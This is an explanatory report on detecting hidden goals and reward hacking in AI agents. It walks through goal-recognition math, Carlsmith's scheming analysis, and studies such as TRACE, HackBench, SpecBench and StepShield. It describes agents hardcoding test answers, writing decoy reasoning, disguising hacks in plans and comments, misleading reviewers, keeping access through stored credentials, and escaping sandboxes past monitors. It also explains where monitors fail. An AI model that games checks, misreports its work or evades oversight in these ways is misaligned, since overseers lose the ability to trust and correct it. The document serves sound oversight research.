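| 1 | 4.7% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 403 | 29% |

The same three steps are strong evidence of another goal if the agent is efficient, but almost no evidence if it is wasteful. The invented cost of 10 matters much less than the agent's efficiency. Even if there were no other way to keep access, the result at β = 2 would still round to 29%.

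The second column shows what an overseer would have to measure, which is how often agents that want only to fix the test add a job like this. Finding such a job is alarming if those agents add one in only one run out of 400, but it means very little if they add one in a third of their runs.

### Which β fits a real agent?

*Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza, 2020) describes β as a parameter the observer tunes according to how close to optimal the agent seems. Current agents often take more steps than people do, which is a reason to set β low, but no single value fits all their habits.

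Writing tests is the clearest example of a detour that doesn't suggest another goal, because it is as much of a detour for an agent that wants to keep access as for one that doesn't. Adding the two new tests raises the cost from 4 to 6 for an agent that wants only to fix the test, and from 7 to 9 for one that also wants to keep access, so D is 2 for both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for any β, and the probability that the agent wants to keep access stays at 0.1%. The tests wouldn't hide the nightly job either. When an overseer observes all five extra steps, the probability at β = 2 is 28%, almost the same as for the three credential steps alone.

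Yet the formula badly underestimates how often honest agents write tests. At β = 2, it gives a 1.8% chance that an agent with the plain goal adds both, whereas most of the successful patches in the Microsoft study edited a test file. No positive β can produce a majority, because the formula never gives a detour that adds steps more than a 50% chance. Those agents seem to treat tests as part of the job, so the overseer's list of goals should include "fix the test and leave it covered by tests". The method also allows different weights for different steps, so the overseer could weight storing a credential more heavily than adding a test.

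Duhamel and colleagues point to another weakness in the formula. In their example, an agent walks in a loop that makes one destination look likely to a person, but the formula ranks two others above it because it reduces the whole path to a pair of costs for each goal. They note that the agent may have changed its mind, disliked some paths or met an obstacle missing from the map. All of these have equivalents in software. For example, an agent that starts to restructure a file and then decides against it leaves a record that looks like a detour, even though it never had a second goal.

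The formula also compares only the best plan that includes the observed steps with the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes those steps, the formula gives them a 50% chance, although 25% would be more natural. This could matter a great deal for coding agents, because a programming task can have far more than four equally good solutions.

### The goal has to be on the list

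The calculation above considered only two goals. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues note in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) that the standard definition of goal recognition assumes the true goal is among the candidates. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), which evaluates language models as observers, also uses a fixed list of candidate goals.

For the date parser, an obvious candidate is missing. The agent may have thought that the team would like its code tested every night. Suppose that 5% of agents would think so, and that the three steps suit this goal exactly as well as they suit keeping access. At β = 2, the result changes completely:

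| Goal | Prior probability | Chance of taking the three steps | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the test | 94.9% | 0.25% | 4.4% |
| Fix the test and have the code tested every night | 5% | 99.75% | 93.7% |
| Fix the test and keep access | 0.1% | 99.75% | 1.9% |

The steps are still strong evidence that the agent wanted more than a passing test. But they are equally likely whether the extra goal is helpful or worrying, so they can't be used to distinguish the two, and the probability of the worrying goal falls from 29% to 1.9%.

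To tell the two goals apart, the overseer needs a step where they would lead to different choices, like the gap in Baker and colleagues' wall. A token that can only read the code is enough to run the tests. If the agent could have stored one just as easily but chose a token that can also change the code, that choice is a detour if its goal is nightly testing, but not if its goal is lasting control. An overseer would learn more from that choice than from the number of extra steps.

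### Why behavior alone is not enough

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows roughly how the agent plans. Without that assumption, the inference fails in a more basic way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't distinguish an agent's goals from its planning flaws using behavior alone. They also argue that preferring simple explanations does not help.

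They divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π = p(R). The policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation. The observer knows the whole policy and has to recover p and R from it.

The trouble is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. Whatever R we choose, we can pair it with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. The paper is about human preferences, but the argument works equally well for the date-parser agent. All five of these explanations predict the same nine steps:

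| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To fix the test and keep access | Efficiently |
| To fix the test | With a habit of adding nightly jobs |
| To take exactly these actions | By taking whatever action it values most at that moment |
| Nothing | By taking these actions whatever it wants |
| To leave the test broken and lose access | By always doing the worst thing for its goal |

Watching the agent on more tasks does not help, because the observer in the theorem already knows what it would do in every situation.

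A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the last three explanations, though most people would dismiss them as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any complete explanation has to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. "It wants nothing and takes these actions" is about as simple as an explanation can be, because it adds almost nothing to a description of the actions. A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, since it must also record which actions were mistakes and how large they were. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the last row, hardly changes the complexity.

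Some parts of the argument are stronger than others. The claim that any reward function fits any policy has a short proof. The claims about simplicity depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture supported by examples from psychology. The paper also finds that measures of complexity that count running time don't remove the problem.

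Still, people regularly judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what reasonable goals and planning look like. They call these normative assumptions and argue that no one can derive them from observation alone.

### Assumptions that restore the inference

Ramírez and Geffner's formula makes two such assumptions: that the overseer has a list of plausible goals, and that the agent usually prefers efficient plans. These let the overseer draw conclusions about the agent's goals again. But the formula treats departures from the most efficient plan as random noise, and real mistakes are often systematic. Baker and colleagues would count a repeated detour as good evidence of a subgoal, but Gemini probably kept deleting the test script out of a habit learned in training.

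An overseer could learn an agent's habits from its ordinary work and look for departures from them. This assumes the agent did its ordinary work for the goals it was given. If the agent had added a nightly job to every repair to keep access, the overseer would record nightly jobs as one of the agent's habits and not flag them.

Training on examples with known goals avoids that problem. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019) found that neural networks trained on such examples predicted goals better than the cost formula in five artificial domains. Overseers seldom have examples of agents whose hidden objectives are known, unless researchers create such agents, as Anthropic did with the model that added chocolate to recipes.

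The overseer could also assume that habits don't adapt to obstacles as goals do, then block the scheduling tool and run the task again. An agent with only a habit would probably drop the nightly job or report an error, while one whose goal was to keep access might look for another way to do so. By the theorem, even finding another way wouldn't prove that the agent has a goal, because some planner without one would behave identically, though few overseers would take that explanation seriously.

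The remaining option is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and be calling because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and be calling because his confidence suggests that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could read the program that produced her decision, we could see whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behavior.

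This works only if the parts of the program are labeled accurately. A language model's chain of thought provides readable labels, but they are not always reliable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead looks for information about goals in the model's internal representations. It argues that the assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring rewards from behavior, are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

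### Does a hidden objective slow an agent down?

A hidden objective might also require an agent to do extra thinking, even if it adds no steps to the plan. Some researchers have therefore suggested that training models under pressure to be fast would make hidden objectives less likely. Their argument is mostly about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can gain power later.

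Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes three kinds of reasoning that a schemer needs and other models don't. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its real goal. It has to keep checking whether it could now escape human control, even though its overseers may be setting traps. If it also sabotages work in the meantime, it has to plan the sabotage and keep its cover story consistent. A dishonest agent asked why it stored a credential has to invent a reason that fits everything else it has said, whereas an honest agent can give its actual reason.

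However, a schemer may have a simpler goal, because a great many goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, and training may favor the simple ones. Carlsmith uses rough numbers to compare this advantage with the disadvantage of the extra reasoning that scheming requires. If a model performs at most 10,000 sequential computing steps per input, and deciding to scheme takes ten of them, that decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Representing a more complicated goal might take a millionth of the model's parameters, or 0.0001%. Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal.

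But Carlsmith calls this calculation "very initial and hazy" and thinks that both effects could easily be too small to matter. Training would have to be very sensitive for a difference of 0.1% to affect the result, and choices such as how much room a model gets for its reasoning could matter far more. A model with some form of memory might also decide once to scheme and not have to reason it out again for every input, which makes the estimate harder to apply to agents that keep notes through a long task. People often deceive each other successfully despite the extra effort it takes, and deception gets easier when the deceiver is much more capable than the person they deceive. Stronger pressure for speed might still make a difference, but Carlsmith warns that some ways of applying it come close to using less capable models.

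Penalizing complex plans is a poor substitute for pressure to reason less, because a schemer can think more without adding steps to its plan. A schemer that waits for a good opportunity can act exactly like an honest agent until then. Its plan for the date parser would have only the four necessary steps, so it would lose no reward. An agent that tried to secure access early would be penalized, but so would one that added the nightly job because it thought the team would want it, and by just as much.

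## Are reward hacks more complicated than honest work?

A nightly job adds steps to a plan because it serves a goal beyond the task. Reward hacking has no such need for extra steps, because the agent aims for the same score as an honest one and may be able to get it with less work.

A shortcut replaces the task with something easier that earns the same score, such as hardcoding the answer to the failing date test. A persuasive failure leaves the task undone but makes the failure hard to notice. Suppose the repair is scored by a person instead of a test. The agent could rewrite the parser as one long function full of nested conditions that works on the few dates a reviewer is likely to try but fails on many others. A reviewer who can't follow the code can judge the repair only by those few dates.

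A complexity penalty could encourage shortcuts, which tend to make work simpler, and discourage persuasive failures, which may make it more complicated. Some hacks combine the two, as when a model copies an answer and then writes a page of reasoning that seems to derive it.

### How early does the reward become available?

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, present a way to detect copied answers of this kind. They call it TRACE, for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. (An unrelated dataset of coding trajectories has the same name.) They assume that a model using a loophole can earn the reward long before its written reasoning ends, whereas an honest model needs most of its reasoning to get there. The method has five steps:

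1. Take a finished response and cut its chain of thought at several points.
2. After each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Estimate the reward at each cut. For math, the model answers five times and the estimate is the share of answers that earn the reward. For code, it answers once, and the estimate is usually the share of tests that the program passes.
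4. Plot the estimated reward against the share of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
5. Compare the score with the model's average before reinforcement learning. A higher score counts as a hack.

These invented numbers show the calculation for two responses that both end with the full reward:

| Share of reasoning kept | Reward, honest response | Reward, copied answer |
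|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| TRACE score (area) | 0.28 | 0.98 |

TRACE resembles the removal test from coding studies, applied to reasoning. It deletes the end of the reasoning and checks whether the model still earns the reward. A high score means the model could have earned the reward without most of what it wrote.

### Hacks with ordinary-looking reasoning

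To test the method, the researchers planted loopholes and trained small models until they learned to use them:

| | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Math | The correct answer stands before the question, like a problem number | Any negative answer earns the reward |
| Code | The prompt contains the solution and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing the word "else" earns the reward |

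A response was labeled a hack if it failed once the scoring loophole was closed, or if the model failed when the hint was replaced with a wrong one.

One math problem asked how many carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard, and the planted number was 0. The model calculated that the horse would earn 128 carrots and pay 126 in rent, a gain of 2, but then concluded that the most the horse could earn was 0. In another response, the model derived 22 and submitted −22.

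The researchers compared TRACE with monitors that read the chain of thought. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that really are hacks with the share of hacks that the method flags. A perfect score is 1. In a test on one model with 3 billion parameters, which saw problems with and without planted hints, the results were:

| Task | TRACE | Chain-of-thought monitor |
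|---|---|---|
| Math | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Code | 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

The monitors were much larger than the model they checked, with 72 billion parameters for math and 32 billion for code. In math, logical errors like the one about the carrots exposed many hacks. In code, the model wrote a plausible explanation for a solution it had copied, which left almost no sign of the hack for the monitor to detect.

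An overseer could not have told which model was cheating from the length of its reasoning, which changed in similar ways for hacking and honest models as training went on. The TRACE score rose sharply only for the hacking models.

How complicated a hack looked depended more on the loophole. With the "else" loophole, the smallest model stopped writing reasoning, so TRACE had nothing to cut. A larger model submitted a program full of needless if-else branches. That program would have a high McCabe cyclomatic complexity, but only because the faulty scoring happened to reward a word that creates branches.

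More complex hacks were easier to detect. When the researchers disguised a hint as a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12, models took longer to learn the hack, but they then had to write out the calculation, so the larger monitor could catch them. It more often missed the simplest hacks, where the hint gave the answer directly.

TRACE also gives a high score to an honest model that knows the answer early and keeps checking it, and Wang and colleagues have not yet tested a correction for this. The method assumes that the model wasn't hacking before training, and the loopholes planted to test it are simpler than real ones. In one demonstration, the researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to work out the loophole from them. It succeeded, but their instructions had told it that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning.

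### How a penalty can favor the shortcut

An honest four-step repair of the date parser scores the same as a hardcoded answer, but honest attempts can take more steps or fail. Suppose 70% need eight steps to succeed, because the first correction breaks something else, and 30% fail after twelve. The penalty is again 0.05 for each step beyond the reference plan's four.

| Attempt | Steps | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
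|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, succeeds (70%) | 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Honest, fails (30%) | 12 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Honest, average | 9.2 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Hardcoded answer | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty raises hardcoding's advantage over honest work from 0.30 to 0.56. Penalizing extra steps only in successful attempts would still raise it to 0.44. In training, the penalty would therefore strengthen the pressure to hardcode.

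The same applies to reasoning. A model that copies an answer can drop its page of decoy reasoning and still give the same answer, while an honest model may need a page of reasoning to find it. A penalty might still help by removing the decoy, since a copied answer is easier to recognize without it, but only if someone checks for copying.

Some hacks do take more work than the honest solution. In Gui's study, some models searched a project's history and raw storage for a missing answer, which may have taken many steps. If the task takes fewer steps than the search, a penalty favors doing the task. Whether a penalty discourages hacking therefore depends on how hard the task is compared with the loophole, and agents have the most reason to look for loopholes on tasks they find hard.

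### Failures that reviewers approve

The best-known evidence that reward hacks can be more complicated than honest work comes from an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers usually use an automatic rater instead of people during training, because collecting human ratings is slow.

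For the programming part, the researchers first watched people check code and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The stand-in therefore gave a program the full reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, then asked ten students with Python experience to judge programs it wrote before and after training. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

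Training barely improved the correctness of the model's programs, but students approved them 14.3 percentage points more often. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, students approved 29.6% of the incorrect programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase wasn't due to carelessness.

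The incorrect programs had also become harder to read. They contained fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and had higher cyclomatic complexity (more possible paths through the code). In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and it had a clearly separated checking function where a reviewer could easily find the mistake.

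Supporters of a complexity penalty would expect this pattern, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Wen and colleagues compared the incorrect programs of two models. To use complexity as a warning sign, an overseer would need to know whether a model's incorrect programs are more complex than its correct ones. If training made all its programs denser, complexity wouldn't help identify the bad ones. The measures also conflict, since an overseer who counted functions would have rated the misleading programs as simpler.

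### Did a length limit make the code denser?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the experiment's code. The paper concentrates on the other half of the experiment, in which a model answered questions about a story and argued for its answers. The training program cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model lacked the information it needed to find the right answer. The reward model, which scored the arguments, was never given the story. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing but has little chance to learn to answer correctly.

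The three researchers reran one version of this half with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. The hacking also disappeared when they restored the shortened stories and kept the other changes, though the model then learned little. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers often lack the time to read everything.

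The programming experiment had similar but milder faults. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have pushed the model toward denser programs, which are harder for people to read. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or the human reviews, so this is only a possible explanation, and the rise in false approvals that Wen and colleagues reported still stands.

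If the explanation is right, it reverses the lesson for overseers. A hard length limit is a crude complexity penalty. Helper functions take up space, so the limit encourages a model to leave them out and put everything in one block. The limit would then be partly responsible for the code that misled reviewers.

### Hacks that come with an excuse

A more recent study found that simpler material can also be persuasive. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models to trick the software that runs their tests. They then passed programs down a chain of agents, each using the previous agent's test-passing programs as examples when writing its own.

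When the agents were copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the tasks were hard, one of these hacks spread long after the original model had left the chain. The agents added code comments that presented the hack as legitimate, and these comments became more frequent and more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a rare hack with such comments would multiply its share of the passing programs by 3.4 from one agent to the next (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3). Without the comments, the estimate was below 1, so the hack would die out.

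Here the hack did include extra material that mattered, but that material was comments, which honest agents also write in large numbers. A measure that counts comments would penalize both the hack and honest work, and one that ignores them, as many measures of code size do, would miss the excuse they contain. An overseer would have to read the comments to find it.

### One command among hundreds

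A hack can also be a small part of long and otherwise honest work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark built from the trajectories of agents doing machine-learning research. It contains 169 trajectories with reward hacks, and monitors have to identify the commands responsible. The median trajectory has 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 score of only about 0.65.

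These figures can't show whether reward hacking goes with long, complicated work, because every trajectory in the benchmark contains a hack, so there are no honest ones to compare. The researchers also made 128 of the 169 trajectories by having a language model insert a hack into the record of an agent's run and adjust the later results to match. The length of such a trajectory comes almost entirely from the original work. Adding one command to a run of 263 makes it 0.4% longer, which no overseer would notice from the number of steps.

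The other 41 trajectories contain hacks that agents committed on their own. Some trajectories also have many hacking commands, up to 383, so a hack is not always a single small act. HackBench's categories are varied enough that we should expect some hacks to shorten the work and others to lengthen it:

| Example of a hack | Likely effect on the amount of work |
|---|---|
| Write a results file that reports a perfect score | Much less, if the agent skips the experiment |
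| Submit stored predictions from earlier methods as a new method | Much less |
| Report the best version of a model instead of the final one | About the same |
| Change the grader to keep the best run instead of the average | Slightly more |
| Add the test data to the training data | Slightly more |

The removal test could even mark a reward hack as essential and the honest work as unnecessary. Suppose an agent runs a real experiment with 263 commands and then overwrites the results with a perfect score. If success means getting a high score, an overseer could delete nearly any of the 263 honest commands without changing the outcome, but deleting the command that wrote the false results would lower the score.

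### Larger tasks have larger gaps

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, report what looks like a direct link between size and hacking. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. Agents can see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together, as the task description requires. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

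Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

An agent that passes every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 percentage points. The researchers found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The relationship is loose, with size accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

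But this comparison uses the size of the reference solution, which measures how much work the task requires. That size is the same whether or not the agent cheats, so it doesn't measure excess complexity. The result suggests that overseers should check large projects more carefully, but it gives them no reason to suspect an agent whose program is longer than necessary.

The gap also covers more than reward hacks that deliberately exploit a flaw, which were rare. More often, agents built each feature separately, without the shared structure the features needed to work together. In one database program, the part that groups records couldn't use columns from joining two tables. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that many of these failures came from a lack of ability.

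A complexity penalty could also discourage that missing shared structure. Programs can pass the visible tests without it, so an overseer who relied on those tests would judge it unnecessary in any program that had it. Penalizing it would push agents toward the separate pieces that fail in real use.

The clearest deliberate exploit in the benchmark was much smaller than the honest attempt. The task was to build a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored what they printed in a lookup table.

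| Codex's attempt | Lines of code | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |
| Real compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |

The real compiler came earlier in the same run. The software that chose between attempts picked the lookup table because it passed more visible tests, and a penalty on lines of code would have made that choice more certain. Zhao and colleagues could tell the two apart because they had tests the agent hadn't seen.

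### How openly do plans state a hack?

The evidence so far concerns finished work, but an overseer who approves plans in advance sees only what the agent chooses to write down. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence about what agents write in such plans. They took two of the models they had trained to hack and gave them a new role, writing plain-language plans for other agents to carry out. Another language model then judged which plans contained instructions for the coding agent to cheat and how open those instructions were.

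One planner stated the hack openly in nearly all of its plans that contained one, and the other did so in about two-thirds. The remaining plans presented the hack as a legitimate part of the solution, such as an extra file that the program supposedly needed. An overseer could catch the open hacks by reading the plans, without measuring their complexity. A disguised hack might add only one ordinary-looking step, which a complexity score would treat like any other.

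Overseers shouldn't expect every agent to be this open about its hacks. Both planners were small models writing for a coder that needed clear instructions, and they had no particular reason to hide the hack from it. When the less open planner had written code itself, it almost never acknowledged the hacks in its reasoning. An agent that writes a plan for an overseer's approval has more reason to disguise a hack than one that is instructing a coder.

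## Are longer plans and longer reasoning harder to monitor?

An overseer who can't count on agents to disclose their hacks needs a monitor to find them. The monitor can read the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. These can differ greatly in length, since an agent might reason for ten pages and then change one line, or run 200 commands with little explanation. Extra actions seem to give a monitor more chances to make mistakes, but extra reasoning usually gives it more evidence.

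### How soon does a monitor notice a bad step?

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) measured how quickly monitors notice that a coding agent has started doing something harmful. The researchers began with 127 incident patterns, some of which they had seen in real deployments. In one, an agent setting up a team's automated build system added a scheduled job that kept running, much like the date-parser agent's nightly job.

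The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write pairs of trajectories based on these patterns. Both trajectories in a pair have the same task, but the agent does it faithfully in one and departs from it at a chosen step in the other. Each trajectory has 3 to 20 steps.

The monitor reads one step at a time, and only its first alert counts. Its early intervention rate (EIR) is

EIR = harmful trajectories flagged at the bad step or up to three steps later / all harmful trajectories flagged

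If the date-parser agent's first bad step is step 8, where it stores the credential, an alert at step 8 or 9 counts as early. An alert at step 5, where the agent writes the test for 29 February, counts as a false alarm even though the agent misbehaves later. The rate excludes harmful trajectories that the monitor never flags, so a monitor could score well and still miss most of the harm.

On held-out incident patterns, a monitor built on GPT-4.1-mini flagged 95.4% of the harmful trajectories and had an EIR of 0.89. A monitor that searched for 847 fixed text patterns flagged 86.1%, but its EIR was 0.23, about the same as for alerts at random steps.

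To study length, Felicia and colleagues used a larger set of 1,278 paired trajectories, on which the language model did worse overall. The last column here is a rough calculation from their description of how they chose lengths and bad steps:

| Length of trajectory | EIR of the language-model monitor | Expected EIR of an alert at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| 3–8 steps | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 9–14 steps | 0.59 | 0.33 |
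| 15–20 steps | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The monitor's rate falls by a third, from 0.71 to 0.47, but the rate expected from random guessing falls by more. In a six-step trajectory that goes wrong at step 3, four of the six steps count as early, so a random alert has a 67% chance of being early. In an 18-step trajectory that goes wrong at step 9, the chance is 4 in 18, or 22%. The monitor's lead over guessing is larger on the long trajectories than on the short ones, so the fall in its rate is weak evidence that longer plans are harder to monitor.

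Another test gives weak evidence of a real effect. The monitor's EIR was 0.59 when it could look back at the previous five steps and 0.55 with the whole trajectory. Felicia and colleagues think the early steps distracted the monitor, though the difference is small.

### Runs of hundreds of steps

Even the longest of these trajectories is short for a current agent. The median trajectory in HackBench, the set of machine-learning runs with reward hacks, has 264 commands, so StepShield can't show how well monitors work on runs that long. Its trajectories are also tidier than real logs, and each has a single point where the agent goes wrong, whereas a real agent may drift from its task gradually.

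One problem that surely grows with length is false alarms. On the patterns kept aside, the language model raised an alert on 5.6% of the harmless trajectories. If these averaged 13 steps, as the whole dataset roughly does, and errors were independent, the monitor wrongly flagged about 0.44% of steps. For a harmless run of 264 commands, the chance of at least one false alarm would then be

1 − (1 − 0.0044)^264 ≈ 69%

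The overseer could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more harmful steps. The monitor's error rate per step may be higher or lower on long runs, so the 69% only illustrates how quickly small error rates add up.

Misbehavior that takes many steps may be easier to catch. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, recent models escaped from the weakest sandbox without triggering an alert more often than earlier models. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

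Whether length makes an agent harder to monitor depends on where the length comes from. One stored credential among 263 ordinary commands is easy to miss, but an escape that needs a long chain of unusual commands gives the monitor many chances to detect it. A penalty on every extra action would shorten the ordinary work around a bad step, which might make the step easier to catch. But it would also push a misbehaving agent toward the simpler escapes, which the monitor missed more often.

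### How researchers score monitorability

Research on written reasoning uses a different kind of test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behavior that the overseer cares about. The company built 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them, of three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can find the reason for the agent's changed behavior.
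- Process evaluations use problems with only a few routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- Outcome-property evaluations ask the monitor to predict a fact about the result that researchers can check, such as whether the agent hacked a coding task.

The score for these evaluations is g-mean². Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, give its simplest form:

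g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. Suppose an agent does 100 coding tasks and hacks 20 of them:

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest runs left alone | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% | 0 |
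| Flags everything | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20% | 0 |
| Flags half the runs at random | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Reads the reasoning with some success | 15 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 87% | 0.675 |

Because most runs are honest, a monitor that flags nothing can still have high accuracy. It scores zero if we instead multiply the share of dishonest runs it flags by the share of honest runs it leaves unflagged. An overseer who flagged runs by tossing a coin would score about 0.25.

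The intervention evaluations are harder to score, because the researchers have to know that the hint changed the agent's behavior. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error of this kind in OpenAI's original results. The researchers sampled 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without it, and kept any problem where the behavior seemed more common with the intervention. Some of those differences were due to chance, so on those problems the monitor had no effect to find. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can, this produced an apparent drop in monitorability late in training. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to choose the problems and the rest to score them. With that correction, too few valid problems remain late in training to report a score.

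### What a monitor gains from longer reasoning

OpenAI found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that read only actions and final answers. Increasing the monitor's reasoning effort helped more when it could read the agent's reasoning. But the results varied between evaluations, and monitorability was very low in one that tested whether a model adapted its moral judgments to please the user.

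A likely explanation is that a model must reason either in the text it writes or in its internal computations. If a problem takes ten steps and the model writes down nine, a monitor can follow most of the reasoning. A larger model can do more of those steps internally before it writes the next word, so a monitor may find fewer of them in the text.

The researchers tested this by training a family of models of different sizes and running each at several levels of reasoning effort. They found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be nearly as capable and easier to monitor, but would use more computing power. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing and the small loss of capability.

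For example, suppose a large model repairs 80 of 100 broken programs with a paragraph of reasoning for each. A smaller model repairs 78 with two pages of reasoning for each, and a monitor can find more of the hacks in that longer reasoning. Choosing the smaller model means two fewer repaired programs and more computation to generate the extra pages. The size of this tradeoff is uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model only once and tested capability on math, science and coding problems similar to those in training.

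Overseers can get more reasoning with fewer resources by asking for it afterwards. OpenAI kept the original task, reasoning and answer in the model's context, then asked follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The monitor read both the original reasoning and the new reasoning. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned briefly at first, and asking repeatedly improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor read the model's reply but not the reasoning behind it. In the date-parser case, the team could ask the agent why the nightly script needs a stored credential and give the monitor the agent's reasoning about that question.

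OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary. Still, an overseer can limit follow-up questions to the plans that seem to need them, whereas a model set to reason longer uses extra compute on every task.

These results don't imply that padding makes reasoning easier to monitor. The models in these tests wrote more because they were doing more of their thinking in text. Decoy reasoning of any length can mislead a monitor, including the kind produced by the copying models in the TRACE experiments.

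### When room for longer reasoning made it less clear

Xiong and colleagues found an effect that seems to contradict OpenAI's. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems three times, each time with a different limit on response length, then measured g-mean² on problems from several fields.

| Response limit in training | Math problems | Code problems | Science problems | General problems | Average |
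|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

With the longest limit, the model solved slightly more problems, but its average monitorability score was close to 0.25, the score expected from a coin toss. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the extra room encouraged rambling, repetitive reasoning, which makes it harder for a monitor to find the parts that matter.

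The two results are compatible. OpenAI varied how long a finished model reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues varied how much room a model had to reason during training. A finished model might well be easier to monitor when it writes more, even if a different training run would have taught it to write more clearly. But the training result comes from one small model and one kind of training data, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

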